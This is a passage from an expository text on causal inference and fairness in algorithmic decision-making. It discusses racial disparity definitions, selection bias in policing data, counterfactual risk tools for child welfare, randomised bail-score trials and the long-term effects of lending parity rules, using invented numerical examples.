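The overall gap is 22 percentage points, but among applicants from similar families it is 10. The other 12 points arise because a larger share of Black applicants come from poorer families.

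The employer could satisfy a causal definition of fairness by removing only the 10 points, and would then hire 39% of Black applicants and 51% of white ones. Mitchell and colleagues point out that health researchers, by contrast, define disparities to include back-door paths. Those researchers would therefore report a disparity of 22 points.

Definitions of "disparity" differ. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2024) defines a disparity as a causal effect, direct or indirect, that includes at least one unjustified step. By that definition, the 12 points are a difference between racial groups but not a racial disparity, because no arrow leads from race to family status. *Recommendations for Using Causal Diagrams to Study Racial Health Disparities* (Howe, Bailey and colleagues) defines a health disparity as a difference in health related to social, environmental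 or economic disadvantage. Applied to hiring, that definition would include the 12 points without requiring an analyst to show that a person's own race caused the poverty.

A court deciding whether this employer discriminated needs the 10-point figure, or some part of it. A city that wants less unequal employment should start from the 22-point figure, because it can also address poverty.

Some researchers deny that race has confounders. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, a 2018 review, quotes Kaufman and Cooper's view that every measurable social or medical fact about a person is "downstream" of their race. Adjusting for these facts would then remove part of race's effect. The review's own answer depends on timing. Family status at birth may confound race because of earlier history, while status in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator.

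### The disparity that would remain

A regression on the invented hiring data gives

chance of being hired = 60% − 10% × (1 if Black) − 30% × (1 if from a poorer family)

where the percentages are points. It is tempting to read the first coefficient as the effect of being Black, but that raises all the problems of imagining someone with a different race. In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed another reading in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding and mediating variables*. The coefficient can represent the disparity that would remain if the racial groups had the same distribution of family status.

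To check this on the example, give Black applicants the white applicants' family backgrounds and keep the Black hiring rate at each level:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%

White applicants' rate is 51%, so 10 points of the gap would remain and 12 would disappear. The number is the same as before, but it now describes a change in family status without a change in anyone's race.

This reading assumes that, within each racial group, nothing unrecorded affects both family status and employment. If educated parents earn more and also help their children find work, for example, a programme that only gave poor families money would close less than 12 points of the gap. The calculation also assumes that employers would treat Black applicants from better-off families as they do now, even if there were many more of them.

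In *Rejoinder*, a reply to two commentaries, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) say they aimed to interpret such regressions without imagining an intervention on race, and to explain how the interpretation changes when the analyst controls for status later in life. Suppose that adding a variable for college degrees reduces the race coefficient from 10 points to 4. Among applicants from similar families, closing the racial gap in degrees would then reduce the hiring gap by 6 points and leave 4, provided that no unrecorded factor affects both degrees and hiring.

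An analyst who mistook degrees for a confounder would report 4 points as the whole effect of race and omit the other 6. The opposite error can occur if the file records parents' income but not their savings, because some of the apparent effect of race may then come from savings. The 2018 review warns of both errors, which can make the same coefficient too small or too large.

*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) applies the approach to the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that funds medical research. Its review panels discuss about half of the proposals they receive. In data from 2014 to 2016, the panels discussed 56.4% of proposals from white scientists and 43.9% of those from Black scientists.

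Before a panel meets, assigned reviewers give each proposal a preliminary score. Prakash and colleagues calculated what would happen if Black applicants' scores had the same distribution as those of white applicants with the same gender and ethnicity in the same part of the review system. They kept the share of proposals that each panel discusses fixed, because one proposal's success can displace another. The estimated remaining disparity was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalising career stage, type of degree and the institution's level of funding made little difference.

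Panels use those scores to decide which proposals to drop, so the score result is not very surprising. The next question is why the scores differ, so Prakash and colleagues recommend looking for causes upstream of the scores.

### Racism as the cause

Some critics think these calculations focus on the wrong causes. Krieger and Davey Smith (2016), in *The tale wagged by the DAG*, criticise VanderWeele and Robinson among others for treating race as a fixed feature of a person that nobody can intervene on. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) In their view, racial categories exist only in relation to one another, and changing that relationship changes the categories and what they mean for people's health. They write that "the relevant counterfactual pertains to racism, not 'race'".

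Their main evidence is the end of Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in parts of the United States until the mid-1960s. They cite studies finding that abolishing these laws narrowed the gap between Black and white infant mortality by more than anti-poverty programmes, new public health insurance and desegregated hospitals could explain. A researcher who took race as given and studied only income would have missed one of the most effective interventions on record.

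In the hiring graph, their objection means treating history as something people can change, as well as a common cause to adjust for. A law against segregation could alter family wealth, schools and employers' behaviour at once. The coefficient on race after adjusting for family status cannot predict the law's total effect.

The criticism applies more to the choice of intervention than to VanderWeele and Robinson's arithmetic, which doesn't require race to be biological or permanent. The full title of their rejoinder includes the question "Upon What to Intervene?" The Jim Crow studies also depend on a causal comparison, which a graph can represent with an arrow from the law to infant deaths and the anti-poverty programmes as possible confounders.

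Krieger and Davey Smith are right that graphs handle feedback awkwardly. If racism produces unequal conditions, and people then cite those conditions to justify more racism, the analyst needs separate variables for each period. Graetz, Boen and Esposito (2022), in *Structural Racism and Quantitative Causal Inference*, attempt something similar with a survey that followed US adolescents into adulthood. They model how several racialised systems together affect the risk of heart and metabolic disease over time, instead of comparing people by a single race variable.

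Robinson later expressed some of the same dissatisfaction in *What Social Epidemiology Brings to the Table* (Robinson and Bailey, 2020), which argues that quantitative causal inference has not adequately addressed the methodological problems that matter most in studying social causes of disease. Bailey also co-wrote the recommendations by Howe and colleagues, which respond to calls for health researchers to study racism and not race alone. The diagrams by Howe and colleagues are simplified templates that a researcher can modify for a particular outcome and hypothesis, or for another group difference rooted in disadvantage, such as gender.

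*Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research* (2025) questions the assumption that using race as a proxy for racism removes the earlier difficulties. Relabelling the race variable as "racism" leaves the data unchanged, so a Black patient who grew up in a segregated city still has the same value as one who arrived from abroad last year. Measuring segregation itself, as Hanna and colleagues suggest, distinguishes the two patients.

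### People missing from police records

History affects who has money, and officials often decide who appears in the data. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a risk tool may pass a fairness test among arrested people even if the police arrested them unfairly, because the test only covers what happens after the arrest. The same can happen with loans if lenders discourage some people from applying.

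The problem is especially severe for studies of police violence. Police files usually describe the people officers stopped and leave out those they saw and ignored. In a hypothetical example, officers encounter 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians, and 200 in each group are behaving suspiciously. The officers stop all 400, plus 200 Black pedestrians who are doing nothing unusual.

| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
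|---|---|---|
| Suspicious and stopped | 200 | 200 |
| Force used against them | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Not suspicious but stopped | 200 | 0 |
| Force used against them | 20 (10%) | – |
| Force per stop | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Force per encounter | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

The officers stop some Black pedestrians for no reason and are rougher with suspicious Black pedestrians than with suspicious white ones. An analyst who compared the rates of force per stop would still find no difference between the two groups, because the unnecessary stops add calmer encounters to the Black average. If the officers had treated the Black pedestrians as they treated the white ones, they would have used force 40 times instead of 80.

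Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo set out this problem in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020). A person's race can affect whether police stop them, and a stop can lead to the use of force. The decision to stop someone also depends on what the officer saw, which may not be recorded. Analysing only stops therefore leaves out part of the effect of race on the use of force and can distort the estimate of the rest. They reanalysed New York City's stop records and found that the usual comparison can severely understate discrimination or miss it completely.

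Their correction depends on ρ, the share of stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Suppose that officers never stop someone only because the person is white, use force only during stops, and would have used it at the white rate in the stops they would have made anyway. Among stopped Black people, the effect of race on the use of force is then

F(Black) − (1 − ρ) × F(white)

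where F is the rate of force per stop. In the example, ρ is 1/2, so the effect is 20% − 10%, or 10 points, which is 40 of the 400 people. With ρ at zero the effect would be zero. The police file alone cannot reveal which value is right, so Knox and his co-authors also calculate the range of effects that the data allow.

One reply is *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, by Johann Gaebler (who worked on the admissions theorems described earlier) and others. It argues that biased arrests need not prevent researchers from detecting discrimination in a later decision, such as a prosecutor's choice to file charges. As long as the data include everything relevant that the prosecutor considered, researchers can compare similar cases, however those cases reached the prosecutor.

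This answers a narrower question. In the pedestrian example, a comparison limited to suspicious people would correctly find that officers used force against Black people 10 percentage points more often after a stop, but it would miss 20 of the 40 extra uses of force because those happened in unnecessary stops. The condition is also easier to meet for a prosecutor who works from a written file, which researchers can read too, than for an officer who reacts to a gesture that nobody writes down.

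Qingyuan Zhao, Luke Keele and two co-authors responded in *A Note on Post-Treatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* by recommending a ratio of risks per encounter, which equals the ratio of force per stop times the ratio of stop rates. Here that is 1 × 2, so Black pedestrians face twice the risk. Their reanalysis of New York data supported Knox and his co-authors' conclusion that the ordinary comparison may severely understate the disparity.

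Calculating the ratio requires an estimate, from outside the stop data, of how many people of each race the police encounter. If the true number of Black pedestrians were 2,000 instead of 1,000, the risk of force would be 4% in both groups and the ratio would be 1. Counts of residents, drivers and people out late at night differ, and the choice among them can affect the result more than any calculation done on the stops.

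A graph can show that selection could produce a pattern, but not that it did. Krieger and Davey Smith describe a long dispute about why a mother's smoking appears to protect babies with low birthweight against death. Several researchers drew birthweight as a collider and concluded that the pattern was an artefact of selecting small babies. Krieger and Davey Smith suggest that babies who are small for reasons other than smoking may have suffered worse damage before birth, and note that the graphs for the two explanations have a similar structure. Researchers need other evidence to find out which mechanism operates and whether a suspected bias is large enough to explain the result.

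### Selection in fairness graphs

Selection is easy to notice in police data. It is less obvious in many standard datasets for fair algorithms, although it affects the causal definitions themselves. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) examines two assumptions that most of these graphs share. The first is that the sensitive attribute shares no causes with any other variable in the graph. The second is independent noise, meaning that the unrecorded influences on each variable are unrelated to those on every other.

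Write A for a person's sex and X(a) for the grades and other features they would have if their sex were a. Together, the two assumptions imply

X(a) ⊥ A

where the symbol means "is statistically independent of". Researchers call this condition ignorability. A randomised trial guarantees it for a treatment. For birth sex in a whole population it is roughly plausible. Among law school applicants, it would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would all have gone to college, taken the admission test and ended up with the same range of marks as the women who applied. In the 1950s, most of them would probably never have reached college.

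In another invented example, half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women have strong grades, so sex has no effect on grades. But discouragement keeps many women from applying to law school. The applicants are 500 men, 300 of them with strong grades, and 200 women, 180 of them with strong grades. So 60% of the male applicants have strong grades, compared with 90% of the female applicants.

Both sex and grades affect whether someone applies, so the application is a collider. In a graph with the arrow sex → grades, fitted only to applicants, the 30-point difference would appear as an effect of sex. A predictor that is counterfactually fair under this graph would have to remove the supposed advantage by marking down women with strong grades or marking up men with weak ones.

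Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under a model with these two assumptions satisfies demographic parity in the data used to fit the model. If the assumptions are false, the causal calculation guarantees nothing beyond demographic parity, and a predictor that is counterfactually fair under the true model need not satisfy demographic parity.

The paper's disability example shows who may be disadvantaged. Suppose a condition halves the time someone can study each day. An applicant who has it and still earned good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional. The model treats that applicant the same as an average applicant without the condition, so it doesn't correct for the difficulty that the definition was meant to address.

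Fawkes and colleagues rule out ignorability in the widely used Adult dataset without knowing the true graph. The dataset comes from a US census and includes only people who worked some hours and earned more than $100 in the year. Women are included at about 0.48 times the rate of men. If ignorability held, a woman would have been about 2.1 times as likely to be included had she been a man, with everything else that would have followed from that. This is impossible for a woman who meets the inclusion rules, because her chance of inclusion is already 100%. A dataset that passed this test could still violate the assumptions.

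An analyst can defend leaving selection out of a causal graph in three ways. The data may cover the whole population, as a census does. Selection may be unrelated to the sensitive attribute and the features, as in a random sample. Or the influences on selection may cancel out exactly, which is hard to justify in practice. Selection also matters for path-specific fairness, because researchers usually need independent noise to calculate effects along separate paths. The Berkeley admissions data, for example, include only people who applied.

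For race, Fawkes and colleagues reject ignorability even in the whole population, because the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Kusner and colleagues suggested adding the parents' race to the graph and treating it as a sensitive attribute too. In the hiring example, that could reclassify some of the 12 back-door points as an effect of the parents' race. But the parents' race is also correlated with the grandparents' wealth and neighbourhood, so the analyst faces the same problem one generation earlier.

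### A record for each common cause

No graph can trace causes back indefinitely, so the analyst has to stop somewhere and should write down where and why. The NIH study by Prakash and colleagues provides most of the information for such a record. They asked how the disparity in discussion would change if preliminary scores were equal.

| Possible common cause or filter | Status | Reason and consequence |
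|---|---|---|
| Gender and ethnicity | Drawn and measured | They may go together with race, so the comparison holds them fixed |
| Review group | Drawn and measured | Standards differ between groups, which could affect both scores and discussion |
| Qualities of a proposal that the scores miss | Unmeasured | They could affect both the score and the panel's choice, which would make the estimate wrong |
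| The decision to apply | Drawn in an alternative graph | The data contain only submitted proposals |
| Childhood circumstances | Left out | They matter here only if they affect both scores and discussion by some route the recorded variables do not block |

The reason in the last row is inferred from their question, and a full record would state such reasons. "Left out" should mean that the analyst considered a cause and can defend omitting it. An important cause that is missing from the data still belongs in the graph, marked as unmeasured, so that readers can see which estimates it could bias and analysts can later use a sensitivity analysis to test how much it matters.

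Analysts should explain how they used each common cause, even when it is measured. In the hiring example, adjusting for family status at birth, which is measured, reduces the reported gap from 22 points to 10. An analyst who reports only the 10-point gap should say that it excludes the 12 points associated with poverty. Analysts should list common causes of a decision and its outcome separately, such as a judge's impression of a defendant, because they confound the effect of the decision.

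The entries also have to change with the research question. A study of how equal scores would affect proposals already submitted may reasonably omit childhood circumstances, but leaving them out would be a serious omission in a study of why fewer Black scientists apply.

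## Estimating what a decision does to people

An agency's records show each family's outcome only under the decision officials made, so one of the family's two potential outcomes is always missing.

Suppose a child-protection agency has received reports about two groups of 1,000 families each. The outcome is another report of harm within six months.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without help | 60% | 30% |
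| Risk with help | 20% | Unknown |
| Share helped | 80% | 0% |
| Recorded rate | 28% | 30% |

Officials recognised the danger in group H and helped 80% of its families, which lowered its recorded rate to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. A tool that learns from these records will therefore rank group H below group L.

Following the tool would lead to more families having another report. The agency now helps 800 families in group H, and 580 families across the two groups have another report. Suppose help would also cut group L's risk by two-thirds, to 10%. If the agency moved its 800 places to group L, 740 families would have another report, 140 in group L and 600 in group H. A new version of the tool, fitted to the new records, would then point the agency back to group H.

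### Risk if nobody intervenes

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose that a tool should predict the outcome under one stated decision, usually the decision not to intervene. Let D be 1 if officials intervene, and let X be everything in the family's file. The two kinds of tool estimate different quantities:

Standard tool: E[Y | X]

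Counterfactual tool: E[Y(0) | X]

Nobody observes Y(0) for the families that officials helped. Coston and colleagues need three assumptions to estimate it anyway:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the family's potential outcome under the decision it received, and a decision about one family doesn't affect another.
- Exchangeability: among families with the same file, those whom officials helped and those whom they left alone would have had the same risk without help. In a causal graph, this means that X blocks every back-door path between the decision and the outcome.
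- Positivity: every kind of family had some chance of receiving no help.

If these hold, E[Y(0) | X] equals E[Y | X, D = 0], and the analyst can fit the tool to families that received no help. In group H, 120 of the 200 such families had another report, which gives the correct 60%.

Testing the tool is harder because the unhelped families are not typical. In the example, 420 of the 1,200 unhelped families (35%) had another report, but the average risk without help across all 2,000 families is 45%. This can be corrected by using the tool's own predictions for everyone, or by weighting each unhelped family by 1 divided by its chance of going unhelped. With weighting, each unhelped family in group H counts five times, so the group's 120 reports count as 600.

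Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It averages the following quantity over all families:

s(X) + (1 − D)/(1 − π(X)) × (Y − s(X))

Here s(X) is the predicted risk without help and π(X) is the estimated chance that officials help. Suppose the analyst's model wrongly puts group H's risk at 50%. It predicts 500 reports in the whole group, including 100 among the 200 unhelped families, but those families actually had 120. The formula multiplies the shortfall of 20 by 5, because one in five families was unhelped, and adds the result to 500, which gives the correct total of 600.

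If the predictions are right but the analyst thinks that officials helped only 60% of the group, the weight is 2.5 instead of 5. There is no shortfall to multiply, so the estimate is still 600. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 550. The estimate is therefore correct if either model is right, provided that exchangeability holds.

### Error rates for outcomes that nobody saw

Coston and colleagues redefine the usual error rates in the same way. A false positive is now a flagged family that would have been fine without help:

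False positive rate: P(flagged | Y(0) = 0)

False negative rate: P(not flagged | Y(0) = 1)

The change can reverse a comparison between two tools. Without help, 900 of the 2,000 families would have another report, and 600 of those are in group H. A tool that flags group H therefore finds 67% of the 900, and one that flags group L finds 33%. In the recorded outcomes, 580 families have another report. The first tool finds 280 of them (48%) and the second finds 300 (52%), so the second tool would wrongly score higher on a conventional test.

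Measuring error rates on outcomes that the decision has already changed can also make a model look unfair when it isn't. In an example from Coston and colleagues, a model perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor, but girls have sports practice during the tutoring sessions, so only boys attend. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without tutoring, and tutoring helps 30 of those boys pass. The model flagged all 30, so its recorded false positive rate is 30 of the 90 boys who passed, or 33%, compared with zero for girls. Adjusting the model to close this gap would mean changing correct predictions.

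Coston and colleagues show on simulated data that equalising recorded error rates can make the true rates unequal. Two groups had the same risk without help and benefited equally from it, but officials helped 71% of one and 40% of the other. The researchers calculated false negative rates from average scores instead of yes-or-no labels. At first the true rates were 0.50 in both groups, while the recorded rates were 0.58 and 0.56. A standard method equalised the recorded rates at 0.63, but this changed the true rates to 0.58 and 0.64. The group that officials had helped less had the higher true rate, so the tool would miss more of its members who needed help.

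They also prove that equal recorded rates imply equal counterfactual rates only if several terms, which depend on how officials treated each group, happen to balance. They see little reason to expect such a balance where officials have treated the groups differently.

An analyst could instead equalise the counterfactual rates, and *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) offers a method for adjusting scores to do this. But this enforces counterfactual equalized odds, one of the definitions that Nilforoshan and colleagues found to produce dominated policies when used as constraints. The counterfactual rates are more useful for identifying the people a tool misses than as a target.

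### Calls about children in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues tested the method on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide after each call whether to investigate, and each file contains over 1,000 features. The outcome was another call within six months. Earlier work on the county's calls had predicted whether a child would be removed from home, but removal happens only after an investigation, so it can't be used to learn what happens to families who aren't investigated.

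According to the doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual tool ranked families more accurately than the standard tool, which understated their risk. The standard tool looked better when the comparison used recorded outcomes instead.

Since nobody knows the true Y(0), the researchers also compared both tools with social workers' later decisions. If each tool flagged half of all calls, roughly the share that staff investigated, the counterfactual tool would flag 73% of the cases that ended in a child's removal. The standard tool would flag just over half of them, little better than choosing calls at random. Given one case that ended in removal and one that didn't, the counterfactual tool would rate the first as riskier 62% of the time and the standard tool 48%.

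This check depends on social workers judging risk competently, and 62% is a modest score. But a tool that rates the most serious cases no higher than the others would be hard to justify.

The comparison by race also changed. The counterfactual tool seemed poorly calibrated when judged by recorded outcomes, because staff investigated Black families more often, which lowered their recorded rate of second calls. The doubly robust estimates showed good calibration for both Black and white families. But a second call still depends on someone choosing to report the family, so if neighbours or teachers report Black families more readily, the new method will reproduce that disparity in its scores.

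To rank families by benefit instead of risk, an analyst also has to estimate Y(1), and can do so in the same way from families that officials did help. In the invented example, this works for group H, where the benefit is 40 percentage points, but not for group L, where no family received help. The 10% figure used above was a guess, and no analysis of those records could replace it with an estimate.

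### When officials know more than the file

Exchangeability fails if officials act on something not recorded in the file. Suppose that in half of the calls about group H the child sounds frightened. Those families have an 80% risk without help and the others 40%, an average of the same 60%. Officials help all 500 families with a frightened child and 300 of the rest. The 200 unhelped families all come from the lower-risk half, so the analyst will report a 40% risk without help for the whole group. Doubly robust estimation would give the same wrong answer, since nothing in the file distinguishes the two kinds of family. Analysts can calculate how much such a missing variable could change the result, but they can get a better estimate if chance played some part in the decision.

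Sometimes a rota assigns cases to officials who differ in strictness. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that use these differences in strictness. In a hypothetical court, two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 600 |
| Reoffended after release | 160 | 90 |

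The lenient judge released 200 more people than the strict judge, and 70 more reoffended. The people only the lenient judge would release therefore have a 35% risk of reoffending (70/200), compared with 15% for those the strict judge released. The analyst can calculate this without knowing what either judge saw in court.

The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge would, and that the judges don't differ in other ways, such as the conditions they attach to release. It doesn't cover the 200 people whom both would detain. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the assignment of judges in New York City to estimate average risk by race. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

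### The Dane County trial

A more reliable approach is to randomise. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw a risk score, because they couldn't randomise bail itself. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe this experiment as the first real-world trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

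The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which rates an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return. Court staff calculated scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

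The early data cover 1,891 people. The judge imposed cash bail on 25.2% of them without the score and 25.6% with it. The counts that Imai and colleagues published give these figures by race and sex:

| Received cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |
| Non-white women | 17 of 81 (21%) | 6 of 73 (8%) |
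| White women | 24 of 115 (21%) | 27 of 131 (21%) |

The racial gap among men was 4.5 points without the score and 3.3 with it, a change that could easily be due to chance. The fall among non-white women looks large but is based on very few cases, which is why Imai and colleagues did not estimate separate effects for white and non-white women.

We can't tell from rates of cash bail whether the score led to better decisions. Imai and colleagues therefore compared people with the same potential outcomes, such as those who would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided. Within these groups, the score had no significant effect on the racial gap among men. It may have widened the gap between men and women, mainly by making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men at risk of committing violent crime.

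The researchers had to assume that their data contained everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's conduct in order to sort people into types. But the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, and the researchers had none of this information. The results changed little in a sensitivity analysis, but they became much more uncertain for women.

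Ben-Michael and colleagues later avoided that assumption. They call cash bail unnecessary if the person would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Nobody can count such people directly. But because the case numbers work like a lottery, the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond must be about the same with and without the score. In the published counts, 52.4% of people without the score and 53.1% of people with it received a signature bond and had no new crime on record. Unnecessary cash bail must therefore have been about 0.7 points less common with the score, though its level in either group is unknown.

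That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy overall, or among white or non-white people separately. They point out that the method works even if judges rely on facts the researchers never see.

They could also put bounds on what would have happened if the court had followed the recommendations. Unnecessary cash bail would have been more common, particularly for non-white people. Without the score, the judge's decision differed from what the tool would have recommended in 30% of cases, and the tool's recommendation was harsher in about two-thirds of these. When the researchers had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, make the decisions, the results were similarly harsh, though newer models might behave differently.

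The final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, show that the score influenced decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

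Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the score may have separated risky from safe people poorly in this county, and bail may have little effect. They estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even a perfect prediction of who would offend on a signature bond would do little good, because cash bail would not stop most of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues use an accuracy measure that ignores whether bail prevents the offence, and counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend without it. They acknowledge that a full judgement would need both potential outcomes, with and without cash bail.

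Before these findings were available, the county announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) that it would supply the score for all eligible people in custody from January 2020.

### When a score helps for other reasons

A similar trial in child protection had much better results, although its tool predicts the kind of target that Coston and colleagues criticise. In a trial covering 4,681 children, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether teams of social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of ending up in foster care. Access to the score reduced hospital treatment for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29%, without changing the overall rate of investigation.

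Access to the score also halved the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children. When they had it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no measurable increase in harm.

Judging by their notes, the teams seem to have achieved this because the score saved them some of the work of searching through a family's history, so they paid more attention to what was new in the call. They did not achieve it by investigating more high-scoring children. Studying only the score's accuracy would not have revealed this benefit.

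Isolating a tool's effect is harder without randomisation. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that differences in outcomes between Black and white children shrank after the county introduced the tool. But the county changed other policies and practices around the same time, and the report attributes the reduction to the tool and those changes together.

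### When a trial makes the graph unnecessary

An analyst with the Dane County data can learn whether showing judges a score changes racial gaps in bail without drawing a causal graph, by comparing cases with and without the score within each racial group. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023) recommend this approach in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* for companies that already run many experiments, because drawing a full graph of hundreds of variables is unrealistic and a wrong graph leads to wrong conclusions. Where random decisions would be unacceptable, they suggest switching at random between two algorithms that experts have vetted.

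They also propose a measure called "no-worse-off", which compares each group's outcomes under an algorithm with what they would have been under a baseline, such as a college that admits nobody. Under this measure, the college is responsible only for the difference its decisions make. That suits an audit of the college, but a city that wants to reduce an existing inequality can't use that inequality as the benchmark.

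The graph becomes useful again when the question concerns something that the trial did not randomise:

```
case number → score shown → bail → new crime
score shown → supervision → new crime
unrecorded facts → bail
unrecorded facts → new crime
```

Only the case number determines whether the judge sees the score, so no back-door path links the score to new crime. A back-door path does link bail to new crime, through the unrecorded facts. To estimate the effect of bail, an analyst could use the score as a source of chance variation in bail, as with the strict and lenient judges. That works only if the score affects crime through bail alone, so the analyst has to rule out any path in the graph from the score to new crime that bypasses bail. Imai and colleagues accept that the score might also affect other conditions of release, and Danser and colleagues note that prosecutors and defence lawyers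 saw it too.

Even the simple comparison assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. A judge who learned from the scores might apply that knowledge to cases where no score was shown, which would make the score's effect look smaller. Imai and colleagues included only each person's first case and found no sign of such spillovers.

### Parity rules and later outcomes

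Trials usually follow people for a year or two, but a decision can change the features that later decisions depend on. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and others studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model of lending in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. They examined how a parity rule affects a group's average score.

In an invented example, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, the changes assumed in the simulations. A loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, so it expects to profit only from applicants whose chance of repayment is above 80%.

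The smaller of two groups has 1,000 applicants. Of these, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 70% chance and 700 have a 40% chance. The larger group has 5,000 applicants, and 60% of them have a 90% chance. Without any rule on approval rates, the bank approves 60% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one. If a rule requires equal approval rates, the bank earns most by approving 60% of both, because approving fewer applicants in the larger group would lose it more money than the extra defaults in the smaller one.

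| Share of the smaller group approved | Average change in its scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 points |
| 30% | +11.25 points |
| 60% (equal approval rates) | −6.75 points |

A modest increase in lending would help the smaller group, but the parity rule adds 300 loans to people who will probably default. The average score falls, and the gap between the groups widens.

The 2018 paper proves that equal approval rates and equal true positive rates can each help or harm the group they are meant to protect, depending on how its scores are distributed. In the model, a profit-seeking bank never lowers a group's average score if the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrowers do, as it does here. A lender that profits from late fees might well approve loans that hurt its customers. The paper also shows that parity rules help in more situations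 if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying. In the example, if the 700 applicants really had an 80% chance of repaying, the same rule would raise the group's average score.

The model covers a single round of lending and equates welfare with a credit score. But someone who defaults after borrowing for urgent medical treatment may still be glad to have taken the loan.

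Elliot Creager, David Madras and two co-authors drew models of this kind as causal graphs in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020). A simplified version of the lending graph is:

```
group → score → loan → new score
score → repayment → new score
```

The new score becomes the score in the next round, so the graph needs no loop. The graph also shows that different organisations control different arrows. The bank decides how a score affects the chance of a loan, while a credit bureau decides how a default affects the new score. An analyst can compare interventions by either one. If the bureau halved the penalty for default to 75 points, approving 60% of the smaller group would raise its average score by 10.5 points instead of lowering it by 6.75.

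That calculation relies on modularity, which here means assuming that the bank's lending rule stays the same when the penalty shrinks. But with a smaller penalty, scores would distinguish less well between people who repay and people who don't, and the bank might respond by lending less. The change would also raise scores without making anyone more able to repay. Creager and his co-authors show how to simulate such changes when the analyst knows the mechanisms, and how to estimate their effects from past data when some mechanisms are unknown. Estimating them from past data again requires assumptions about why lenders made the decisions they did.

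Longer simulations have revealed effects that don't appear in a single round. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated a lender that equalised true positive rates, the share of creditworthy applicants it approves, in every round. The groups' rates over the whole period still differed. For example, suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in the first year and 50% in the second. If 90% of one group's creditworthy applicants apply in the first year, compared with 50% of the other group's, and the rest apply in the second, the overall rates are 77% and 65%.

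In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Miriam Rateike, Isabel Valera and Patrick Forré (2024) choose the long-run state they want and search for a fixed policy that leads there from any starting point. Their method requires that the way decisions change people's features stay the same over time. In lending, borrowers with a given score would have to respond to a loan in the same way after years of the new policy as they did before it, and through recessions and changes in interest rates.

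## Finding which cause of a disparity to change

An agency that can estimate the effect of one decision still has to choose which cause of a disparity to change. If one group of patients does worse than another, the reason might be access to treatment, the quality of care, housing, or all of these, and money spent on one cause is not available for the others. Causal decomposition is a way to compare these causes. The analyst measures the disparity, picks one cause, and calculates how much of the disparity would disappear and how much would remain if the worse-off group had the same distribution of that cause as the better-off group.

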